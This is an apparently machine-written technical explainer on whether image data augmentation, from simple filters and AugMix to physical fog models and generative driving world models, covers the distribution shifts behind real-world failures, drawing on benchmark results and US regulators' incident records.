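# Does data augmentation cover the distribution shifts that cause real-world failures?

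## What augmentation, distribution shift and coverage mean

Data augmentation makes new training or test examples by altering existing ones. It is a standard technique in machine learning, especially in computer vision. For example, an engineer adds fog or noise to a labelled photograph, or changes its contrast, and keeps the label. Engineers hope that a model trained on the altered photographs will cope with conditions that nobody photographed. Augmentation is meant to ease the problem of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Whether augmentation covers the shifts that cause real-world failures depends on how closely the artificial changes resemble those shifts, and on whether training with them lowers the model's error in real use.

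Suppose a driving system's developers add artificial fog to its training pictures. On a foggy morning, the car meets a pedestrian whose outline is fainter than in clear weather. It should still give way, so the artificial fog at least targeted the right problem. Later the car comes to a flooded road, where the right action is to stop. Adding fog to pictures of dry roads never produces a picture of standing water. Recognising the water may not be enough either. In the incident that led to a 2026 recall of Waymo's robotaxis, the car detected the flood water and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

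### Augmentation as a change to the training data

Write a training example as (x, y), where x is the input, say an image, and y is the correct label. Choose a set of transformations and a probability distribution Q over them. To augment, draw a transformation T from Q, apply it to x and keep y:

(x, y) → (T(x), y)

*Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation* (2018) describes most ordinary uses of augmentation in this form, where T is a random change of brightness, a mirror flip or a projective distortion. It also studies methods that depart from this form by merging two examples into one. Some of these blend the two labels in proportion to the area each picture takes up, so the label changes but the developer still knows it. The developer also knows the label of a generated scene, having specified what the scene contains.

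With m training examples and n transformations drawn at random, training minimises the average loss over all mn transformed copies. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, work out what this does to the data. If P is the original distribution of labelled examples, the model learns from a new distribution, here P_Q, which gives any set A of labelled inputs the probability

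P_Q(A) = E_{T∼Q} [ P{(x, y) : (T(x), y) ∈ A} ]

The probability of A under P_Q is the chance that a randomly drawn original example falls in A after a randomly drawn transformation is applied to it. P_Q is a mixture of all the transformed versions of the data. It covers a wider range than the original data if some transformations produce images outside that range. If the data already contain every transformed version in the same proportions, augmentation leaves the distribution unchanged.

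Under this formula, an input that no T in the set can produce from any training image has probability zero in the mixture, so the model gets no direct evidence about it. The model may still answer correctly, because neural networks often generalise beyond their examples, but the list of transformations isn't enough to establish whether it will. Augmentation can also widen the range of training inputs in ways that don't help. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) points out that nothing guarantees the extra samples lie in the true tail of the real distribution, that is, among the rare inputs that actually occur.

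Bouyahia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its augmented training set and its expected loss on fresh data from P, the distribution that the training data came from. One term of the bound grows with the divergence between P and P_Q, so aggressive augmentation raises it. Stronger transformations can also make the model less dependent on individual training examples, which lowers another term. Moderate strengths give the best balance. The bound does not include the third distribution, which a deployed system faces in the field, so it offers limited help with real-world failures.

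### Kinds of shift

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the common distinction between covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. This class is too broad for comparing augmentation with failures. It includes both the pedestrian in fog and a pedestrian dressed as a traffic cone, and a fog filter is relevant only to the first. So it helps to split the class in two.

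Appearance shift changes the recorded signal but not the scene or the right answer. Content shift introduces objects, situations, anatomy or people that were rare or absent in training. Prevalence shift changes how often each class occurs, and concept shift changes the right answer for a similar input. Some failures have causes other than shift, such as a decision rule, a hardware fault, a missing safeguard or the way people use the system. The examples below are invented.

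| Kind | Driving | Medical imaging | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance shift | Glare washes out a pedestrian | A new scanner gives grainier images of the same tissue | Low sun puts half the driver's face in shadow |
| Content shift | Cones and barriers close a freeway ramp, a layout rare in training | A patient has an implant of a type absent from the training scans | The driver has a drooping eyelid, and nobody in the training recordings did |
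| Prevalence shift | Cyclists make up far more of the traffic in a new city | A model built in a specialist clinic moves to general screening | Night-shift lorry drivers are drowsy more often than the volunteers who trained the system |
| Concept shift | A police officer signals stop under a green light | A new guideline lowers the size at which a nodule needs follow-up | Hands off the wheel mean inattention in manual driving but not under hands-free assistance |
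| Non-shift cause | The car detects an obstacle and a rule lets it proceed | Staff upload another patient's scan | The system detects closed eyes, but the alarm is too quiet |

Real-world failures are not labelled by the kind of shift that caused them. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) describes software that reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. This sounds like content shift, but a news report is not enough to establish the technical cause. A fall in accuracy does not identify the kind of shift either, because that requires varying one factor at a time.

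*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested three distribution shifts separately, using cropped Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts. The researchers trained classifiers to name the type of business from North American pictures taken in 2019 with a new camera system, then changed the year, the camera or the country while holding the other two constant. Changing the year or the camera had relatively little effect. When the pictures came from France, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods tested helped much. French buildings and shop fronts look noticeably different from North American ones, and applying filters to North American pictures does not reproduce those differences.

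### When the label can stay fixed

Keeping the label y assumes that y is still the correct answer for T(x). Appearance shift fits this assumption well. A foggy picture of a pedestrian has a clear-weather counterpart with the same label, and a good fog filter turns the clear picture into the foggy one. But whether the assumption holds depends on the task. Bouyahia and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, and a large enough sideways shift can push the object out of the picture.

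For concept shift the claim is false by definition. Suppose a developer has pictures of green lights labelled "go" and makes a hundred variants of each, with rain, blur and dusk. The model now has a hundred times as many examples telling it to go. None of them tells it to obey the officer in the junction, and the added practice may strengthen the wrong response. To teach the exception, someone has to supply pictures with the officer in them and label them "stop". (One could file this example under content shift too, if the training data contained no officers. The nodule guideline is a purer case, since the same scan gets a new answer.)

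Augmentation does not cover prevalence shift if T leaves y unchanged and the developer augments every class at the same rate, because each class then keeps its share of the data. A change in those shares can have a large effect. For example, a classifier might flag 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where one patient in three is ill, about 82% of its flags are correct. In a screening programme where one in a hundred is ill, about 8% are correct, even with the same classifier and image quality. Developers can rebalance the classes by copying or augmenting one more than another, but they then need to know the class proportions in the field.

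The difficulty with content shift is producing the picture, although the label would be correct if the picture existed. Filters cannot produce it, but scene generation sometimes can, if somebody has thought of the scene.

### Corruption benchmarks, and the two uses of a transformation

A transformation can serve to train a model or to test one. A corruption benchmark is the testing use in standard form: a test set made by applying fixed artificial distortions, at set severities, to ordinary images. The model for the genre is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 15 main corruptions in four groups:

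- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 distorted versions of the validation set. The quantity of interest is the classifier's average accuracy on c(x) with the label y unchanged, where c is a corruption drawn from the set. This is the augmentation formula with c in place of T.

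To get a single score, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities of a corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and average the result over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 23.9% error on clean images, scored 76.7. Their definition of corruption robustness takes into account how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but the score gives frost the same weight as JPEG compression. The score is therefore good for ranking classifiers but a poor estimate of how often one will fail in a given place, such as a city that rarely has frost.

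The assumption that the label stays the same can fail here as well. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the distortion often hides the object.

Researchers who train and test a model on the same transformation would overestimate its robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore told researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for use during development. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) had already measured how misleading such a test can be. Its networks beat human observers on the exact distortion they had trained on. But networks trained on every distortion in the set except one type of noise were only 11 to 14% accurate on that noise, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70%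 for a network trained on it. To people, the missing noise looks much like one the networks had trained on (the two are random grey variation and scattered black and white pixels). A developer who tested only on the training noise would have seen the 70% and missed the failure on similar noise.

For current models, training data and test corruptions can overlap without anyone planning it. Li and colleagues found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a training set scraped from the web, and observed that recent models' scores on the benchmark have levelled off. A high score may now mean only that the model saw blurry and compressed pictures in training. Their replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six deliberately outlandish distortions, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. These make the test novel again, but they don't resemble what a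 car's camera or a hospital scanner records.

Testing on real data avoids the problem of artificial likeness, and the results can differ from those of synthetic tests. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to unmodified images from new sources.

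### Nominal and demonstrated coverage

A condition has nominal coverage when some transformation in the augmentation set imitates it. It has demonstrated coverage when someone has shown that using the augmentation reduces error on real examples of the condition. Checking for nominal coverage is quick and only requires comparing the augmentation set with a list of conditions. Demonstrated coverage requires labelled data from the condition and a comparison between models trained with and without the augmentation.

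Augmentation can resemble a shift in a measurable way and still lower accuracy on it. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how strongly a benchmark's artificial fog alters images at each spatial frequency, from broad gradients of light to fine detail. They then trained a classifier of small images with random noise that had the same frequency profile. Accuracy on the fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. Matching the frequency profile was evidently not enough to make the noise helpful. Because the test fog was artificial, the experiment does not show how the classifier would have done in real fog.

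Augmentation can also help with shifts it doesn't specifically imitate. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs got 63.9% of them wrong. The team then combined two augmentations during training. AugMix applies sequences of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colour levels, and DeepAugment passes the image through another network while randomly altering that network's internal computations. Neither includes an operation designed to make a photograph look like embroidery, yet the error on the renditions fell to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after). Demonstrated coverage is a matter of degree, since the model still got more than half of the renditions wrong.

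The same combination gave the lowest error on 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr, according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer a likely explanation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained classifiers on overlaid copies of an image, each transformed slightly differently, and tested them on artificial motion blur, which none of the training schemes contained. Schemes that moved or warped the copies helped a good deal, because overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. Schemes that changed only the colours did not help. A transformation can therefore have a similar effect to a condition with a different name, and a list of names will not show this.

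Such spillover is hard to predict, and averages can hide the corruptions on which accuracy falls. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training on Gaussian noise also improved accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C taken together. Yin and colleagues tested the corruptions separately and found that noise training helped with noise and many blurs but made classifiers worse on fog and low contrast. Their explanation is that noise obscures fine detail, so the model learns to rely on the broad pattern of light and dark. Fog and low contrast disturb that pattern.

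## Listing what augmentation changes and what it leaves alone

A useful inventory of an augmentation set records each transformation's input, the settings the developer can vary, the output, and what stays the same at every setting. The name alone is not enough, because "fog" can mean a grey filter over the whole picture, an effect calculated from the distance to each object, or a video generated from a written description, and these produce quite different training data.

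The families differ mainly in where the new information comes from. A filter uses only the original picture and some random numbers. A fog simulation adds a map of distances and a law of optics. A generative model adds what it learned from millions of other pictures or videos, so unlike a filter, it can put an elephant in the road. The methods specific to medical imaging and driver monitoring, such as altered tissue stains and synthetic cabin images, fall into the same families.

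### Geometric and colour changes, noise, blur and compression

The simplest transformations take one image and a few numbers as input. They need little computation, so a training program can apply them with new random settings each time it loads an image.

| Operation | Settings | Effect on the pixels | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift, scaling, mirror flip | Angle, distance, factor | Moves them to new positions | The far side of a parked van, which a real change of viewpoint would reveal |
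| Brightness and contrast | Offset b, factor a | Replaces each value v with av + b, cut off at black and white | Detail in a patch that glare had already turned solid white |
| Noise | Strength | Adds a random number to each value | A cyclist whom the camera failed to record in the dark |
| Blur | Width and direction | Averages each value with its neighbours | One blurred cyclist in a sharp street, unless somebody outlines the cyclist first |
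| JPEG compression | Quality | Rounds off fine detail within small blocks | A frozen or missing video frame |

All of these move, rescale, average or discard values that the camera recorded, or add randomness to them. Mintun and colleagues describe such transformations as changing low-level structure (colours, textures, geometry) while leaving the meaning of the image intact. The label therefore usually stays correct. For the same reason, they cannot produce content shift, so no setting will add a cyclist to a street that has none.

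Keeping the label correct takes some work when a system has to locate objects, because the label includes a box around each object. If the developer shifts the picture 40 pixels to the left, the box has to move too. Mirror flips need more care in driving data, because they reverse lettering and turn a "keep left" sign into "keep right". This is harmless for a detector that only finds signs, but a model that reads them would learn from a wrong label.

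Newer methods have not replaced these operations. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on a large video-generating model, lists resizing, cropping and random colour changes among the steps that prepare the model's training data.

### Mixing simple operations: AugMix

One simple operation at a time gives little variety, and networks tend to memorise fixed distortions. A long series of operations gives variety but soon ruins the picture. AugMix is a compromise: it runs several short series side by side and averages the results. With the default settings of Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, it works as follows:

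1. Start three chains from the original image. For each chain, draw three operations at random, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels, and apply either the first, the first two or all three in succession. Operations that come in different strengths get a random strength each time.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 (from a Dirichlet distribution) and use them to average the three resulting images pixel by pixel. Call the average x_aug.
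3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 (from a Beta distribution) and blend the average with the original: x_augmix = m·x_orig + (1 − m)·x_aug.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second, different version.

The model then makes a prediction for the original and for both versions. Write these predictions, which are lists of class probabilities, as p_orig, p_1 and p_2. Training minimises

L(p_orig, y) + λ·JS(p_orig; p_1; p_2)

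L is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the second term, the consistency loss. This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of disagreement among the three predictions. With M as their average,

JS = ⅓ [ KL(p_orig‖M) + KL(p_1‖M) + KL(p_2‖M) ], where KL(p‖M) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / M_i)

For example, a classifier might put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for the first version and 0.6 for the second. The average is 0.8, the three KL terms are about 0.037, 0.037 and 0.105, and the consistency loss is about 0.059. The loss would be zero if all three predictions were 0.9.

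The correct label y appears only in the first term, which applies to the original image. AugMix thus differs from the basic recipe, which attaches y to every altered copy. The altered copies affect training only through the term that rewards agreement among the three predictions. Three identical wrong predictions would minimize that term, so the first term is needed to keep the predictions correct.

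Each part of the method reduced a classifier's error on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the corruption benchmark with small images. Ordinary training gave 26.9% error. A single random chain per image reduced this to 17.0%, or to 14.7% with the consistency loss. Mixing several chains gave 13.1% without the consistency loss and 11.2% with it. More blending does not always help, since adding Mixup, which blends two different photographs, raised the error to 13.3%.

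AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, from 80.6 to 68.4. The score fell by 21 points on contrast but only 8 on fog and 7 on brightness.

The standard recipe omits changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, along with noise, blur and blanked-out patches. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues removed these because they overlap with the test corruptions. An engineer preparing a car for low sun has no such reason to leave out brightness. But colour operations need checking because they can change what an image appears to show. In an example from the same paper, one makes a bird look like another species, and a similar error would matter more with a traffic light.

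AugMix also suits image classification better than object detection. It overlays shifted copies of an image, so a pedestrian appears faintly in several places. The label "contains a pedestrian" is still correct, but a box with exact coordinates doesn't fit all the copies.

Augmentation helps more with corruptions that resemble the augmented training images. Mintun and colleagues trained models on all 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations, five geometric and four colour, combined as in AugMix. They measured how close each scheme's nearest outputs came to each corruption in a network's internal representation of images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, closer schemes tended to give clearly lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). In a separate test with impulse noise, a small share of close examples was enough to give the benefit. But on new corruptions chosen to be far from the standard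 ones, augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse, although some still beat plain training. So AugMix covers corruptions similar to the output of its operations, but its average benchmark score doesn't show how similar they need to be.

### Fog from a formula

Physically based augmentation starts from a model of how weather affects light. For fog the standard model is Koschmieder's law:

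I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is a pixel's brightness in the clear picture, and I is its brightness in the foggy one. A is the brightness of the fog, which comes from daylight scattered towards the camera. The transmission t is the fraction of light from the object that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the density of the fog.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05. Solving exp(−βd) = 0.05 gives d ≈ 3/β, so β = 0.03 per metre means a visibility of about 100 m. For an object 50 m away, t = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

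For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat (J = 0.1) stands in front of a lighter wall (J = 0.5), both 50 m away, with A = 0.8. The coat becomes 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78 ≈ 0.64 and the wall becomes about 0.73. The difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.09, or 22% of its original value. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, that is a drop from 102 levels to 23. The difference would be about 76 levels at 10 m and only 5 at 100 m.

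Adding synthetic fog to an image requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used a neural network that estimates distance from a single image. They rejected another method, which filled in the gaps between laser measurements, partly because it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away. Fog based on those distances leaves the background clear while the foreground fades. To set the fog's brightness, they sampled pixels more than 1,000 m away, removed any colour, and limited the result to a range taken from over 2,000 real daytime fog images. If the colour isn't removed, a clear sky tints the fog blue, whereas the droplets in real fog scatter all colours about equally.

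Many driving systems also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The simulation weakens the lidar echo from each object and calculates a second echo from the fog itself. If the fog's echo is stronger, the measured point moves closer to the car and becomes a phantom obstacle. The same visibility setting controls both sensors, so the simulated fog is equally dense in the camera and lidar data.

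The inventory should record β or the visibility in metres, because papers label fog density differently. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) calls β = 0.03 "light fog" and 0.12 "very heavy". Mohamed and Huang call fog with a visibility of 150 m (β = 0.02) moderate. If both papers use metres, the light fog in the first is thicker than the moderate fog in the second.

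Labels can go wrong here too. Mohamed and Huang kept all the original boxes, even in training images with a visibility of 50 m. At that density, a pedestrian 100 m away keeps about 0.25% of the original contrast, which is less than one brightness level. The detector is therefore trained to detect a person who isn't visible in the image.

The formula also omits a good deal of what happens on a foggy road:

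- It uses one β for the whole scene, while real fog is patchy. Some researchers vary β with random noise patterns or with height above the ground.
- It uses one A, which suits daylight. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them, and the formula produces no such glow.
- It ignores light that scatters more than once on its way to the camera. Simulations that include more of the scattering exist but need far more computing.
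- It leaves the camera alone. In real fog, droplets may settle on the lens and the automatic exposure may change, which alters the brightness and noise of the entire picture.
- It keeps the crisp shadows of the sunny original, which real fog would soften.

Mohamed and Huang point out that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in dense fog. Real fog therefore also brings some prevalence shift, which no optical model would reproduce by adding fog to a picture of a busy sunny street.

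Their results show how much these gaps can matter. They trained detectors on clear and artificially foggy versions of 270,000 images from Waymo's public driving dataset and scored them by mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1). On artificial fog with 150 m visibility, training on that fog raised the score from 0.264 to 0.319. On 1,140 real foggy images from another dataset, the detector trained on clear weather scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on a single fog density and 0.059 for the one trained on mixed densities. All three scores are very low, probably because the real images come from a different region and a different camera, and scores this low could hide a modest benefit. Still, the experiment doesn't show that artificial fog covers real fog.

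Artificial fog did slightly better as a first stage of training, before a second stage on real fog. A detector trained only on the real foggy images scored 0.255. Adding the artificial stage lowered the score at the usual learning rate, but at ten times that rate the detector scored 0.257 and 0.261 with the new fog images and 0.267 with an older artificial dataset, Multifog KITTI. The team compared learning rates on the test images, so some of this small gain may come from picking the best of several attempts.

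People found the new fog more convincing than the older kind in 93% of 440 comparisons, but it was no better for training detectors. How realistic augmented data looks to people is evidently a weak guide to whether it will help.

Other teams have had more success with simulated weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on simulated fog improved the labelling of regions in real foggy scenes, and training on simulated rain improved detection in real rain. Simulation can help, but each new system and dataset still needs to be tested on real weather.

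### Generative editing and driving world models

A diffusion model, trained on a large collection of real footage, generates an image or video by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A text prompt, such as "a rainy street at night", steers the result. With only a prompt, the model would invent a new street, and the labels of the original footage would be useless. Developers therefore add a second input that keeps part of the scene unchanged.

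*Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) describes a video model from the chip maker NVIDIA that offers several such controls. An edge map preserves the outlines of objects while their colours change. A depth map preserves the three-dimensional shape of the scene. A segmentation map, which labels each region as a category such as road or building, preserves the location of each category. What stays fixed depends largely on the control used. For example, an edge map taken from a dry road makes it hard to generate deep water that hides the kerb.

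The tools have since become smaller and more general. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) introduced Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a successor less than a third of the size, and models that generate several camera views from a map of the scene. With Cosmos 3, NVIDIA merged its separate generating and editing models into one.

#### How labels survive, and how they get lost

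Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe a complete pipeline for generating training data. They start with a detailed road map and a 3D box for each vehicle and pedestrian, all taken from the labels of a real drive. They draw these as a video of lines and boxes from the view of the car's camera. A language model rewrites a caption of the original footage for seven conditions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. A video model then fills in the line-and-box video to match each caption, and another model adds the side and rear views. The original map and boxes serve as labels for all the new videos.

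This works as long as the video model follows the boxes. If it leaves out a pedestrian, the label marks a person who isn't there, and if it adds one, the label treats a visible person as background. The team uses a vision-language model to reject faulty clips, and it discarded 3% of the clips. Its instructions mention glitches such as distorted shapes and vanishing objects but don't include the map or the boxes, so the check could easily pass a clip in which a labeled pedestrian never appears.

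Prompts for rare content carry the same risk. One example clip, generated from the layout of an ordinary dashcam video, shows a moose crossing a snowy street. Unless somebody adds a bounding box for the moose, a detector trained on the clip learns to ignore the animal.

#### Measured gains on real roads

Ren and colleagues tested their data on real driving footage, so this is some of the better evidence for the family. They trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without added data, and compared the generated videos with Albumentations, a widely used image-filter library that imitates rain, fog and night. The scores are F1, which combines missed lanes and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. Where the team tried two mixing ratios, the table gives the better result.

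| Real test clips | Real data only | With filters | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 |

The simple filters produced roughly half of the improvement, so both the filters and generated video have been shown to cover these conditions. The advantage of generated video shrinks as real data accumulates. In fog, its relative gain fell from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. The video model was also trained on about 20,000 hours of NVIDIA's own driving footage, so part of the gain may come from real bad-weather footage that the small training set lacked.

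Adding more generated data does not always help. For a detector using all the car's cameras, the score in fog rose from 0.212 to 0.217 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but was only 0.208 with equal numbers of generated and real clips.

A more targeted experiment covered situations that were rare in the training data, such as encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. The team collected real clips of these situations, generated versions in other weather, and added the generated clips to the training set of a model that predicts the car's path. Generated clips made up at most 2% of the data, but average error in encounters with pedestrians and cyclists fell from 0.774 to 0.692, while overall error hardly changed. The developers had already noticed the weakness and found real examples, so the generator did not have to invent the encounters.

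Other teams also find that generated weather can beat filters. *FrozenDrive* (2026) compared training data from its own text-guided generator with data from hand-written filters and two rival generators. At night, its data gave the best detection and mapping scores and the smallest planning errors. The review of realism mentioned above cites a comparison on real bad-weather images. Style transfer, which repaints one photograph in the look of another, did better than formulas and an older type of image generator. The review attributes this to a better balance between realism and keeping the structure of the scene.

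Measures of how closely augmented images resemble real weather can give different results. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) compared generated rain with real rainy images from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam footage. One measure of drift from real rain fell from 0.400 for clear images to 0.062 with generated rain. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how different two sets of images are, fell only from 110 to 98.

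Building the scene in a game engine avoids the labelling problem, because the engine knows where every object is, but the images look artificial. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, trained a vehicle detector on Virtual KITTI, a computer-built copy of streets from the real KITTI dataset with added fog and rain. It scored 0.936 on the virtual streets but only 0.618 on the real KITTI images, so the virtual data was a poor substitute for pictures of the same streets. On BDD100K, which shows different streets, it scored 0.365, slightly better than the 0.256 of a detector trained on real KITTI images, perhaps because the virtual data contained more kinds of weather.

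#### Asking for the condition and getting it right

World models go further than editing by generating how a scene unfolds, including how it responds to the car's actions. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a system built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it through the car's driving actions, the layout of roads and other road users, or written instructions. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo's cars may never have recorded any of these, but the model can draw on the large and varied set of videos that Genie 3 was trained on.

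Waymo's simulated scenes extend augmentation to content shift. Its announcement includes no measurement of how much they improve driving on real roads, so the coverage of these rare conditions is nominal.

A developer also has to specify the scene to be generated. The captions in Cosmos-Drive-Dreams vary the time of day and weather, under instructions to keep the scene and the actions the same, so they add no new events. Prompts can describe ordinary driving in detail. An example in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) specifies sunshine, a black SUV ahead and a stone wall with a metal railing, and states that neither vehicle changes speed or direction much. A developer who wants the SUV to brake hard must think of that event and either write it into the prompt or supply the movement as a separate input.

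The model then has to render the event correctly, which is hardest where real footage is scarce. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often struggle with extreme weather and accidents because their training data contains so few examples. Motion is a particular concern, and *VehDyn* (2026) tests whether generated videos show plausible vehicle movement during emergency braking and lane changes. The best driving model scored 0.718 on its measure of dynamic consistency, while a driving version of Cosmos 3 Nano scored 0.650, up from 0.581 before specialised training. That version scored 2.402 overall, barely ahead of a general video generator at 2.389. A video can show realistic rain but have a car stop in an impossibly short distance, and a planning system trained on it could learn the wrong following distance.

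For concept shift, such as the officer at the green light, a person who knows the rule still has to label the generated clip with the right response, even if the clip is rendered correctly.

### Which shifts each family can produce

The table below shows the nominal coverage of each augmentation family, meaning what it can produce in principle. It leaves out causes of failure other than shift, which changing the images cannot fix. Developers can use any family to rebalance the classes against prevalence shift, but the families differ in how varied the extra copies are.

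| Family | Appearance shift | Content shift | Prevalence shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric and colour changes, noise, blur, compression | Yes, for changes that need no knowledge of the scene | No | By uneven copying; the copies show the same events | No |
| AugMix | Yes, including some effects that resemble its mixtures, such as motion blur | No | As above | No |
| Physically based weather | Yes, for the part of the weather in the formula | No | As above; does not thin out traffic by itself | No |
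| Generative editing of real footage | Yes: weather, light, season, surfaces | Partly, if the control input leaves room and someone labels the new object | By uneven copying, with more varied copies | Only if a person supplies the new answer |
| Game-engine scenes and world models | Yes, within the realism of the engine or model | Yes, if someone asks for the scene and the result is correct | Yes, the developer can set the proportions freely | Only if a person supplies the new answer |

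## Building a list of failure causes from incident records

The comparison requires a list of failures in real-world use as well as an inventory of transformations. The best public source for that list is the incident reports that regulators collect. The report forms cover products, injuries and damage but not how a developer trained the model, so someone has to read each report and work out the likely cause.

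### Who reports, and what prompts a report

Three US agencies keep the main records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The FDA's database of device reports is called MAUDE. Driver monitoring has no database of its own, so researchers have to search the crash records for driver monitoring failures.

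| Record | Who writes it | What prompts it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order crash report | Makers of vehicles and driving systems; operators of automated vehicles | A crash with a serious enough result, if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of it | Vehicle, month, road surface, object hit, a written narrative |
| NHTSA defect investigation | NHTSA | A suspected safety defect, often a run of similar crashes | The crashes and the behaviour they share |
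| NHTSA recall filing | The manufacturer | A safety defect that needs a remedy | Affected vehicles and software, the defect, the fix |
| NTSB investigation | NTSB | A crash the board decides to examine | Vehicle data, images, driver's records, probable cause |
| MAUDE report | Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report; clinicians and patients may | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | Event type, date, problem codes, a narrative |
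| FDA recall record | Usually the manufacturer, with the FDA's classification | A fault that requires correcting or withdrawing the product | Product, reason, general category of cause |

The crash reports cover Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road, and automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task in at least some conditions. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a driver-assistance crash is reportable if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The manufacturer must report it within five days of learning about it. For automated driving systems, a crash is also reportable if a vehicle is towed away, and many minor collisions go into monthly reports. In 2024, driver-assistance crashes that led to a tow-away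 were reportable too, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), so totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

A report filed under the order does not prove that the system was driving when the car crashed, because the order defines two terms broadly. "Engaged" includes a system that the driver switched off 20 seconds before impact, or one that failed to switch on. "Notice" includes unverified claims from customers, lawsuits and the press.

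A defect investigation usually starts from a pattern of incidents. NHTSA opened one into comma.ai, the company behind the openpilot driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride, whose automated cars had been in 16 crashes in Texas. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles, some failed to slow for stopped ones, and some hit objects partly blocking the lane. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

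These descriptions cover what the cars did, but not whether a car failed to detect the other vehicle or detected it and moved over anyway. Augmentation could help only with the first kind of failure. The filing on Waymo's flood recall is more useful on this point because it records that the car had detected the water.

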